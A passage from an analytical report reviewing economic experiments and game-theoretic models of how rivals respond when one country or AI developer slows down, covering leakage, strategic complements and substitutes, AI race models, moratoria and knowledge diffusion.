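
Researchers can rarely tell from field data how governments respond to one another, partly because nobody knows exactly what each government stands to gain. In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs themselves, so they can work out what a purely self-interested player would do when someone else holds back and compare that with what people do.

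### One leader and four followers

Sturm and Weimann tested Hoel's prediction that other countries offset part of a one-sided cut. They used the five-country example described earlier, with 120 economics students playing in 24 groups of five for ten rounds. Each student played the head of a country's delegation at an environmental conference. Before playing, the students had an hour-long lesson on the self-interested outcome, the best outcome for the group and the temptation to depart from it. An on-screen calculator showed them the most profitable response to whatever they expected the others to do. With this help, confusion is unlikely to explain much of their behaviour.

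The experiment had four versions, with six groups in each. Country 1 either did or didn't receive extra money for total clean-up, which stood in for the extra concern h in Hoel's model. It chose either at the same time as the others or before them, in which case they all saw its choice. Each cell gives the predicted clean-up followed by the actual average.

| | Country 1 | Each other country | Total |
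|---|---|---|---|
| Same time, no extra concern | 30 / 40.3 | 47 / 51.7 | 218 / 247.1 |
| Same time, extra concern | 40 / 47.4 | 46 / 51.0 | 224 / 251.5 |
| Country 1 first, no extra concern | 18.4 / 53.0 | 48.2 / 61.0 | 211 / 297.4 |
| Country 1 first, extra concern | 24.6 / 61.6 | 47.5 / 55.2 | 215 / 282.4 |

When everyone chose at once, extra concern raised country 1's clean-up by 7.1 units, and the other four together did about 2.8 units less. That is leakage of roughly 39%, close to the 40% the theory predicts. The match may be luck, since the differences between versions were not statistically significant with so few groups.

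When country 1 went first, it did more clean-up, whereas the theory predicts that a leader will do less and leave more of the work to the others. Its followers also did more on average than countries that chose at the same time as country 1. Total clean-up was higher than in the simultaneous version, by 20% without extra concern and 12% with it. Groups varied so much that these differences weren't significant either.

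Followers cleaned up more in groups where the leader cleaned up more. For each additional unit of clean-up by the leader, each follower cleaned up about 0.6 units more without extra concern and 0.7 more with it. A self-interested follower would have cleaned up 0.1 units less. These figures compare whole groups over ten rounds, and followers could also have influenced leaders. Leaders saw their followers' total after each round, and some may have given up when it stayed low.

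The groups also differed in ways the averages don't show. In ten of the twelve groups with a leader, the leader cleaned up at or near the level that was best for the group. Followers in three of those groups matched the leader until at least the second-last round. In the other seven, most followers took advantage of the leader and the few followers who cooperated. A growing share of followers cleaned up less than was in their own interest, perhaps to punish others or out of frustration.

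Leaders without extra concern earned slightly less than country 1 did when everyone chose at once, while their followers earned about 8% more. Sturm and Weimann report a similar result from van der Heijden and Moxnes's experiment, in which the leader influenced the followers, but not enough to profit from leading.

### The same game with the slope reversed

Reaction functions slope down in the clean-up game, so it can't show whether people follow more readily when they slope up. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, compared the two cases while holding other incentives equal. They had 110 students play in fixed pairs for 30 rounds, each choosing a number from 0 to 28.

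In both games, two self-interested players would choose 14 and earn 27.7 points each. The best joint choice was 25.5, which earned each of them 41.9, and a player who exploited a fully cooperative partner could earn 60.1. The games differed in how a self-interested player should respond to a cooperative move. If the partner went from 14 to 25.5, the most profitable reply was 17.4 under complements and 10.6 under substitutes. (About half the pairs played a mirror-image version in which low numbers were cooperative, which made no significant difference.)

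Potters and Suetens measured cooperation on a scale where 0 is the self-interested outcome and 1 is the best joint outcome. Pairs averaged 0.45 under complements and 0.20 under substitutes. Eleven pairs in each game reached full cooperation and sustained it almost to the end, taking an average of 7 rounds to reach it under complements and 14 under substitutes. The remaining pairs averaged 0.20 under complements and −0.08 under substitutes, slightly below the self-interested outcome.

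Arithmetic explains much of the gap. If one player cooperates fully and the other chooses its most profitable response, the pair scores 0.65 under complements and 0.35 under substitutes. The slope therefore matters most when only one side is trying to cooperate.

Under substitutes, a self-interested player would respond to a one-unit increase in their partner's number by lowering their own by 0.3. On average, players instead raised it by 0.14 in the next round. Under complements they raised it by 0.31, about what self-interest predicts. Potters and Suetens attribute the result under substitutes to people who return cooperation with cooperation, most of whom were in pairs that went on to cooperate fully. In the other pairs under substitutes, the response was only 0.06 and not statistically distinguishable from zero, so those players neither followed nor offset their partners' moves.

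Much of this cooperation was probably aimed at gains in later rounds, because it collapsed when no rounds were left. Under substitutes, pairs that had reached full cooperation averaged 0.85 over the second half of the experiment but −0.05 in the last round.

### When players don't know which round is the last

Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016), in *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, used the same payoffs but replaced the known ending with a 10% chance that the game would stop after each round. When a game stopped, the students started another with a new partner. Each of the 160 students played at least 20 games.

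The advantage of complements disappeared. The average choice was 19.1 under substitutes and 18.7 under complements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Almost 30% of choices were fully cooperative under substitutes, compared with about 15% under complements, but the rest tended to be less cooperative under substitutes.

Mermer and colleagues attribute the first of these differences to the risk of being exploited. A player who cooperates fully while the partner takes advantage earns 10.7 points under substitutes but only 5.9 under complements. Partners in a 30-round game can build trust in small steps, but when a game may end at any moment, someone has to take the risk early. Players did so more often under substitutes, where they stood to lose less. By the later games, about 25% of opening choices under substitutes were fully cooperative, compared with about 5% under complements.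 The published version, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), adds that this early lead faded because players under complements were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative moves.

Players followed each other in both games. Excluding fully cooperative choices, a one-unit increase in the partner's number was associated with an increase in the player's own number in the next round of 0.58 under substitutes and 0.78 under complements. These figures are much larger than those of Potters and Suetens, partly because they are based on the levels of choices, not changes from round to round. Two players who both choose high numbers throughout will appear to follow each other even if neither is reacting.

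Another experiment suggests that the effect of the slope depends on how easily players can change their strategies. In *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion*, Embrey, Mengel and Peeters (2018) had 288 students write a rule in advance for how to answer each possible move by their partner. Players cooperated more under substitutes than under complements when they couldn't rewrite the rule during a game, but the reverse was true when they could rewrite it for a small fee. Upward-sloping reaction functions may therefore do little to increase cooperation among parties that have committed to plans they can't easily change.

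### An AI race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied.

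Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more per round than safe development, whatever the rival did. But it carried the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a company had earned in the race. Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback. The risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

The extra 1.4 points didn't depend on the rival, so only the prize gave a self-interested player a reason to respond to the rival's choices. The table applies Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas to companies that make the same choice in every round. Each cell gives the expected points from always choosing safe, then from always choosing unsafe.

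| Maximum risk of a setback | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 / 109 | 5 / 61 |
| 60% | 59 / 49 | 5 / 27 |
| 90% | 59 / 12 | 5 / 7 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, a company earns more by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does. At 60% and 90%, it earns more by matching its rival, so the choices are strategic complements. Mutual safety is still fragile, because a company whose rival is always safe can win the whole prize by half a step with a single unsafe choice. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that choice adds a setback risk of only about 7%. The rival can deter it only by being willing to respond with an unsafe choice of its own.

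The main analysis covered 338 people. They chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. People's willingness to gamble, measured with a choice between lotteries, didn't predict their choices.

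Fernández Domingos and Han then looked at how people responded to events in the race. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. Among players in a roughly level race who had just chosen safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. A second analysis allowed for some pairs being more prone to unsafe choices throughout. In that analysis, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

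The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for a player one step behind as for a player who was level. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimate went the other way, with those in front slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. Unsafe choices also put players in front, so the leaders included many people already inclined to take risks, which could hide a real effect of being behind. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and don't isolate cause and effect.

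Copying a rival in this race also differs from following a leader who cleans up. At the two higher risk levels, a self-interested player could have good reason to match a rival. A setback harmed only the company that suffered it, so one company's restraint didn't make the other safer. Players therefore lacked the reason that outsiders in the climate models have to offset restraint.

### Differences from real agreements

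The stronger evidence that people match others' restraint even when it is against their immediate interest comes from the clean-up game and from Potters and Suetens's substitutes game. The evidence is also stronger for pairs than for groups. A player in a pair who returns a favour rewards the person who did it, but in a group of five, extra clean-up benefits the free riders as much as the leader. This may be why most of Sturm and Weimann's leaders failed. An agreement that leaves many outsiders is more like the group than the pair.

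The players also had little to lose. In the clean-up game without extra concern, a follower would have earned €27.20 if everyone had cooperated fully and €21.70 if everyone had been self-interested and chosen simultaneously. Both figures include €12 for turning up. The whole prize in the AI race was worth £2. People may give up a pound or two to be fair, but that is weak evidence about whether a company would give up a lead in its main market. Unlike the players, a company's managers also answer to investors, and a government answers to voters.

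None of these experiments let players decide whether to join an agreement. Sturm and Weimann assigned one player to lead, and the other four could follow or free ride but had no agreement to sign. Followers who matched the leader might still have refused a binding commitment, because it would have taken away their freedom to stop matching. Players also learned exactly what the others had done after every round, at least as a total, whereas a developer outside an AI agreement might not know how much the members had slowed down.

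## Formal models of AI races and the response to one developer's slowdown

AI developers may share a danger, as polluting countries do, because a disaster caused by one company's system could ruin them all. But while a country wins nothing by polluting more than the rest, a developer that gets ahead takes some customers, investment and influence from its rivals. When one developer slows down, the danger falls for everyone and its rivals can get ahead more easily. A rival might speed up because it now has a better chance of winning, or slow down because it can win with less effort.

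Economists model this competition as a *contest*, in which each rival's chance of winning a prize depends on its effort relative to the others'. The simplest version leaves out the danger, which helps show the effect of the competition alone.

### A contest between two developers

Suppose a developer puts in effort x, its rival puts in y, and the developer wins with probability x/(x + y). If the prize is worth V to it and each unit of effort costs 1, its expected payoff is V·x/(x + y) − x. The effort that maximizes this is

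x = √(Vy) − y.

This reaction function rises at first and then falls. The table shows it for a laggard that values the prize at 100. Each row's leakage rate is relative to the first row.

| Leader's effort | Laggard's best effort | Laggard's chance of winning | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 24 | 40% | – |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 9% |
| 16 | 24 | 60% | 0% |
| 9 | 21 | 70% | −11% |

When the leader cuts its effort from 36 to 25, the laggard has a better chance of winning and tries slightly harder. If the leader cuts further, the laggard becomes the more likely winner and reduces its effort. A cut to 16 brings the laggard's effort back to where it started, and a cut to 9 lowers it to 21.

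Restraint lowers the leader's expected payoff. If the leader values the prize at 150, its best response to the rival's effort of 24 is an effort of 36, so the two would settle at these levels without an agreement. The leader's expected payoff is then 54. It falls to 50 if the leader cuts its effort to 25, and to 36 if it cuts to 9.

The response is more favorable when the laggard is the one that slows down. If the laggard cuts its effort from 24 to 16, the leader's best response is to cut its own from 36 to 33, a leakage rate of about −38%. The laggard even gains slightly, because the effort it saves is worth more than the reduction in its chance of winning.

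These responses follow a general pattern. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, credits Dixit with showing that a favourite raises its effort when its rival does (strategic complements), while an underdog lowers its effort (strategic substitutes). Dixit's *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987) shows that a favourite that can commit in advance will therefore choose more effort than it otherwise would, and an underdog that can commit will choose less. In the example, the leader would do best by committing to 56 units, which would lower the laggard's effort to 19. The leading developer therefore has a reason to commit to more effort rather than to a slowdown. In an experiment reported in *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992), favourites that moved first did put in too much effort, and underdogs often chose their best response.

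Kirkegaard finds the same pattern in a wide range of contests, as long as effort affects every contestant's performance in the same way. The pattern may not hold when one contestant's results are more variable, as they might be for a developer that pursues unusual ideas.

The response also depends on the number of rivals. If three developers each value the prize at 100, each puts in 22.2 units of effort. If one drops out, the other two raise their effort to 25 each, together replacing a quarter of the effort withdrawn. With three equal rivals, each is more likely to lose than to win, so each responds like an underdog. This may also be why *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* (Possajennikov, 2008) found that committing to a level of effort brings no advantage in a contest between two equal rivals but does when there are more.

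### Several labs and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race with both a prize and a danger. Each of N AI labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A higher share gets the lab to very advanced AI sooner but increases the chance of a catastrophe on the way. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. If none occurs, every lab keeps a stake B, and one also wins a prize Π. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win the prize.

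A lab's payoff is the chance that no catastrophe happens, multiplied by a discount for arriving later and by the lab's expected reward, B + Πp, where p is its chance of winning the prize. Because these factors are multiplied, the danger that rivals create does not directly affect a lab's choice.

For example, suppose that going slowly is worth 10 to a lab and going fast is worth 12, after allowing for the danger the lab itself creates. If its rivals' research leaves a 50% chance of survival, the options are worth 5 and 6. If a rival slows down and the chance rises to 60%, they are worth 6 and 7.2, so going fast is still 20% better. In the usual climate model, outsiders emit more because others' cuts make their next unit of emissions less harmful. That effect is absent here, so only the contest can make a rival respond.

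An extra month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). As a share of the lab's expected reward, the gain from that month is proportional to

Πp(1 − p) / (B + Πp).

When another lab slows down, p rises for the rest. This has two effects. A month's head start adds more to a lab's chances as they approach 50%, which encourages speed. But the lab also expects a larger reward, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it, which encourages caution. When N equal labs are racing and one slows down slightly, caution wins if

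Π/B > N(N − 2).

With two labs, a prize of any size is enough for the rival to follow a slowdown. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the stake that every surviving lab keeps, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. Rivals are therefore more likely to follow a slowdown when there are few of them and winning matters much more than surviving.

The size of the slowdown also matters, as in the simple contest. If one of three labs drops out completely, the other two slow down as long as the prize is worth more than the stake. With a prize of twice the stake, they would therefore speed up in response to a small cut but slow down if the third lab left the race. (This calculation, like Gan's general results, assumes that the danger a lab avoids by waiting another month is larger the faster it is going.)

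Gan's example has three labs and a prize exactly three times the stake, so rivals don't respond to a very small cut. The table shows what happens when one lab makes a larger cut and the other two adjust.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three adopt the restrained lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
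| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab almost stops its capability research, its two rivals each cut theirs from 50% to 35%. Together they remove 30 percentage points after the restrained lab removes 50, a leakage rate of −60%. These large cuts achieve little because, under Gan's formula for arrival dates, a lab that goes from 50% to 35% arrives after about 20 months instead of 18. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have been 61%, so their cuts lower it by only four points. The other 14 points of the reduction come from the lab that nearly stopped.

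A rule that binds all three labs lowers the risk to 6% because it also stops them from racing one another. Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Cumulative hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, while under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, and the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. For the same reasons, each lab would gain by breaking a voluntary promise by all three to slow down, so the promise wouldn't hold.

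Safety work can also reduce risk less than expected. If every lab in the example raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, less than it would if they kept their speed unchanged. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary 2026 agreement on safety checks, to leave the race as fast as before.

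Gan also describes a way to end the race without a rule on speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all of them equally. Each lab would then take into account the full danger of its own work, and together they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private.

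These percentages rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI. Gan assumes the size of the prize, then sets the effect of a head start on the odds to a value that makes racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research. Because the 50% is an input, we can't use the model to learn whether labs really race that hard.

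Some results depend on these choices. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If labs need less than about 13 months to get through the period at full speed, no strength of competition makes 50% their best choice. The labs also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot watch a rival and change course.

### Firms that can see each other's progress

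*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. There is danger only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, and the danger may grow as that gap widens. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

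The firms can race at full speed or *pace*, which means advancing slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Suppose safety work advances at half of full speed. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 2, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them by 1. Each firm's profits then grow at a rate of 1 when both race and at half that rate when both pace.

Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to each firm's growth rate. If the danger from racing is below 0.5 on the same scale, both firms prefer a race, and no equilibrium of the main type that Fudenberg and Koh study keeps them pacing permanently from a level start. (In that type, each firm decides only on the basis of where the two firms and safety research now stand.)

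Racing adds 1 to a firm's growth rate against a rival that always races, because the rival's progress hurts the firm whether it races or paces. If the danger is above 1, racing forever is not an equilibrium, since a leader would gain by pacing at least for a while. If the danger is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each wants to race if it expects the other to.

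Even in the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up. The leader waits for it, and then both pace. Only the more advanced firm's position creates danger, so until the laggard draws level, it can raise its profits without making a disaster more likely. If the laggard slowed down, the leader would also have to wait longer and might decide not to wait at all.

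A rival that ignores a slowdown at first may therefore still follow it later, but while catching up, it looks exactly like a rival that intends to overtake. Fudenberg and Koh compare these cases in an example where the leader has just reached the limit of what safety research can handle. The leader's expected payoff is 0.345 if it never slows down and 0.340 if it waits and the rival then keeps racing. Their formulas imply a payoff of 0.370 if the leader waits and the rival paces after catching up. In this example, the leader should wait if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to pace.

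Leaders do not always wait for safety research in the pacing equilibrium. If the research is far behind, the leader races on, because waiting would mean a long period without growth and with the danger still present. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances quickly, when the danger is greater, and when firms care more about the future.

This model also differs from Gan's, in which every lab adds to the danger and so a slowdown by any of them reduces it. Here, a slowdown by the laggard has no immediate effect on safety, and a slowdown by the leader helps only until the other firm passes it. An agreement that left out the most advanced developer would therefore not reduce the danger unless that developer responded.

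The response can also come in stages if a firm that stops can't start again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance at full speed until stopping for good. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both have stopped. The firms keep earning profits from what they have already built.

In one of their examples, firms compete for shares of a growing market while the danger rises with each step. If one firm stops at level 2, their formula implies that its rival continues to about 2.35. If the firm stops at level 1, the rival stops at 1.80, and if it stops at 0, the rival stops at 1.23. So for each level earlier that the firm stops, the rival stops a little more than half a level earlier. The rival behaves like the favourite in the simple contest, because the further ahead it is, the less another step adds to its market share.

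Even so, neither firm wants to stop early, because the first to stop loses market share for good and the rival's partial response doesn't make up for the loss. The first firm to stop does best by waiting until level 2.75, when the other would immediately stop too. At that point, the danger of another step outweighs the profit from it, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped.

When firms see each other's decisions immediately, they do not go past that level in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and want to stop too. The firms may still have taken considerable risks by then, because each has ignored how its progress hurts the other's profits.

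### Hidden progress and doubts about a rival

All of this depends on how quickly a firm finds out what its rival is doing. AI firms use models internally before releasing them, so a firm could speed up without its rivals noticing for some time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace development can build up a lead during the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival races afterwards.

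The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the technology is more dangerous. With the same growth rates as before and a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 time units if the danger is constant at 0.6, and about 0.61 if it is constant at 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but the second delay is about seven times as long. If the danger is below 0.5, no amount of openness can sustain pacing. The firms can sustain it however long the delay if the danger is above 1, although racing remains an equilibrium.

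Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a company could shorten the delay. Their example is METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In their model, the evaluator would help only in the middle range, where firms are willing to pace but worry about being deceived.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may stop without its rival noticing. The rival then keeps racing, which prolongs the danger and reduces the profits of the firm that stopped. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

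Slow news does not always have this effect. In one example, a race would end in disaster after one time unit on average, and racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. A firm that stops first will probably not survive a delay that long. But surviving with both firms stopped is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, so even a small chance that the news arrives in time can justify stopping.

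This calculation assumes that a rival is certain to stop once it hears the news. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops. A firm that stops alone is betting on its rival's type as well as on the speed of news. Faster news means the firm has less to lose from that bet. But it also means the firm has less to lose by racing until the rival has proved that it stopped, and if both firms wait for that proof, neither stops.

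Faster news can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria for willing firms. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, only racing forever is an equilibrium, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation. If it takes less than 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. The harmful range disappears when each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop above about 12%.

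In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) credit the earliest formal model of an AI race to a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Competitors in the model give up safety for a better chance of finishing first. Roussel and colleagues report that disaster can become more likely in this model when competitors know too much about one another's progress. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) later studied how much rivals invest in safety when they are unsure of one another's capabilities.

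This may be consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's results, because competitors in the 2016 model choose once and can't react afterwards. Information about a close rival can push them to take more risk, but it can't help them reward restraint or respond to a broken promise. Information about a rival's progress may therefore do harm even where information about whether it has slowed down would help.

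### A pause by a frontrunner or a laggard

Roussel and colleagues consider a *moratorium*, or complete pause, on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every area. Two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. A country that races while the other pauses improves its chance of winning. But a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, which harms both countries. A country that pauses can still win, without that risk.

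The result depends on the gap between the countries and on how harmful a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, which the model sets at 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all case with little uncertainty about who will win. The frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. Each cell gives the harm from losing control above which a country pauses.

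| | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Either country, if they are level | 1.6 | 8.9 |

Suppose both countries put the cost at 2.5. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has little reason to take risks. The laggard races, since that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation, which critics of one-sided restraint fear most, *subversion*.

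However, the laggard in this case would race whether or not the frontrunner paused. The frontrunner's pause makes the laggard more likely to win, and therefore makes a loss of control more likely than if both paused. If both countries put the cost at 5 instead, the laggard pauses when the frontrunner pauses and races when it races. The two countries' choices are then strategic complements, and the frontrunner can bring about a joint pause by pausing first, provided that the laggard sees the pause and believes it will last.

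Countries that are level in the race are in a harder position. If they put the cost below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Neither can safely assume that the other will pause, so trust matters, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range.

The formulas also imply, more generally, that a pause by one country never gives the other a new reason to race. If its rival is racing, a country faces some danger whether or not it races too. If the rival pauses, the country's own race would be the only source of danger, so racing becomes less attractive. This holds for any size of lead and any assumed level of risk, as long as losing control is harmful.

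That result is encouraging for supporters of a pause, but it depends partly on giving countries only two options, so a laggard that is already racing can't race harder when the frontrunner pauses. In the simple contest, where it can, the laggard increased its effort slightly after a moderate cut by the leader.

The thresholds also depend on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes, but those surveys didn't ask about a race between two countries. With a risk of 5%, countries that are level in the race would need to put the cost at 2.9, rather than 1.6, before a joint pause became stable. A smaller advantage for the winner, or more uncertainty about who would win, makes a pause easier to sustain.

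In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a laggard can also race while the frontrunner pauses, but this can be a step towards joint restraint because firms can change course. The laggard races only until it catches up, and it adds no danger before then. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each country chooses once and the race ends when one of them wins, so a laggard that overtakes a paused frontrunner cannot then slow down. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that, in a model with several rounds, countries might pause for as long as further safety work is worth more than getting ahead.

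## How ideas, model outputs, chips and staff pass from members to outsiders

Developers that are behind learn from the leading developer by reading its papers, copying its products or hiring its staff. The race models leave out this passage of knowledge, called *diffusion*, and treat each developer's speed as its own choice. When members slow down, an outsider may put more into research and still advance more slowly, because there is less new work to learn from.

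### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, a leader and a follower, that are both developing AI. Each month the follower advances by its own research plus a fixed fraction of its gap to the leader. If a now stands for the follower's own research, δ for the fraction and G for the gap, the follower's speed is

a + δ·G.

Suppose the leader advances 10 units a month and is 60 units, or six months, ahead. The follower's own research adds 2 units a month, and diffusion closes 2/15 of the gap each month, which adds another 8. The follower therefore keeps pace and gets 80% of its progress from the leader's work. The table shows what happens if the leader stops and the follower carries on as before.

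| Months after the leader stops | Gap | Follower's own research | Gain from diffusion | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 2 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 2 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 18.7 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 7.6 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The follower would catch up in six months at its original speed, but it takes twelve because there is less left to learn as the gap closes, which slows it down. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G is the gap when the leader stops.

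Now suppose the follower responds to the halt by increasing its research from 2 units a month to 3. This is leakage when measured by effort. But after six months the follower is advancing only 4.9 units a month, about half its earlier speed, so the leakage rate measured by progress is −51%. The extra effort still lets it catch up in just under ten months instead of twelve.

Diffusion therefore delays leakage but does not prevent it. Once the follower catches up, it has nobody ahead to learn from and advances only through its own research, at a fifth of the leader's old speed in this example. The most advanced AI in the world, which had not improved for a year, then starts improving again.

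Gan's full version lets computing power double every six months and lets better models speed up research. It takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, whose worked example also supplied the numbers for Gan's model of competing labs. The follower starts six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a halted leader. The model fits both figures only if diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The 81% therefore depends on the assumed 12 months, and nobody has measured either figure. In the constant-speed version, the same 12 months would imply a diffusion share of 94% if the follower started four months behind and 58% if it started eight months behind.

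If the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower carries on, the follower overtakes it after about a year, but the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's own research runs at only 13% of the pace the leader could manage at the same date and level of capability.

### When the leader slows down but doesn't stop

In the constant-speed example, suppose the leader cuts its speed from 10 units a month to 5. The gap shrinks towards 22.5 units, where the follower gets 3 units a month from diffusion and 2 from its own research, so it also advances at 5. In the long run the follower slows as much as the leader, a leakage rate of −100%, even though it never decided to match the cut or reduced its own effort.

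This leaves the leader with a smaller lead, so if it later stopped altogether, the follower would catch up in about 7 months instead of 12. A leader that moves more slowly than the follower's own research is eventually overtaken unless it finishes first. In the full version of Gan's model, the leader stays ahead if it spends at least 0.86% of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. The common rule that was best for the labs in Gan's earlier model set that share at 0.06%, which would let a foreign follower overtake after about 13.6 months.

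A badly timed slowdown can also increase the danger. Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. Capping the leader's monthly risk would lower its own risk from 75% to 65% if it had no rival, but with the follower racing, the cap raises the worldwide risk to 97%. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems but less knowledge of how to make them safe. A 12-month pause by the leader at the start lowers the worldwide risk to 29%, close to the 27% that would result if both countries paused for a year.

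These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's development, perhaps by intervening. If both countries pause for 24 months, the risk is 7% under that assumption, but 79% if the second country's development remains dangerous until it finishes too.

### A follower with the leader's computing power

The 12-month figure depends on the follower's own research being weak. Gan keeps the six-month lag and varies how much of the follower's progress comes from its own research. A follower that gets 41% of its progress from diffusion catches a halted leader in 7.6 months, and one that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in 6.0 months.

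A follower six months behind the leader, with as much computing power and no diffusion, needs only 4.4 months to reach the leader's current position. It has today's chips, so it covers the same ground faster than the leader did. A one-sided halt would then gain very little time.

Chips can also build up while nobody uses them for research. If both countries pause but keep adding computing power, a follower that breaks the pause after one year catches up in 8.6 months. One that breaks it after two years catches up in 5.7 months, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed during the pause.

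An outsider could also pool the chips it already has. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that AI progress depends on the computing power inside a single project, not on a country's total. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, barely 1%. If China concentrated its chips better than the United States, it could catch up or take the lead. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing power doubles the speed of research. In the constant-speed example, a follower that quadrupled its research computing power by pooling chips would therefore catch up in about 8 months instead of 12.

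### Published methods and open models

Gan's model represents every kind of learning with one number, δ, but the channels behave differently when members slow down. Published research is the most open channel. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 next year at the low end of that range and fewer than 2,000 at the high end.

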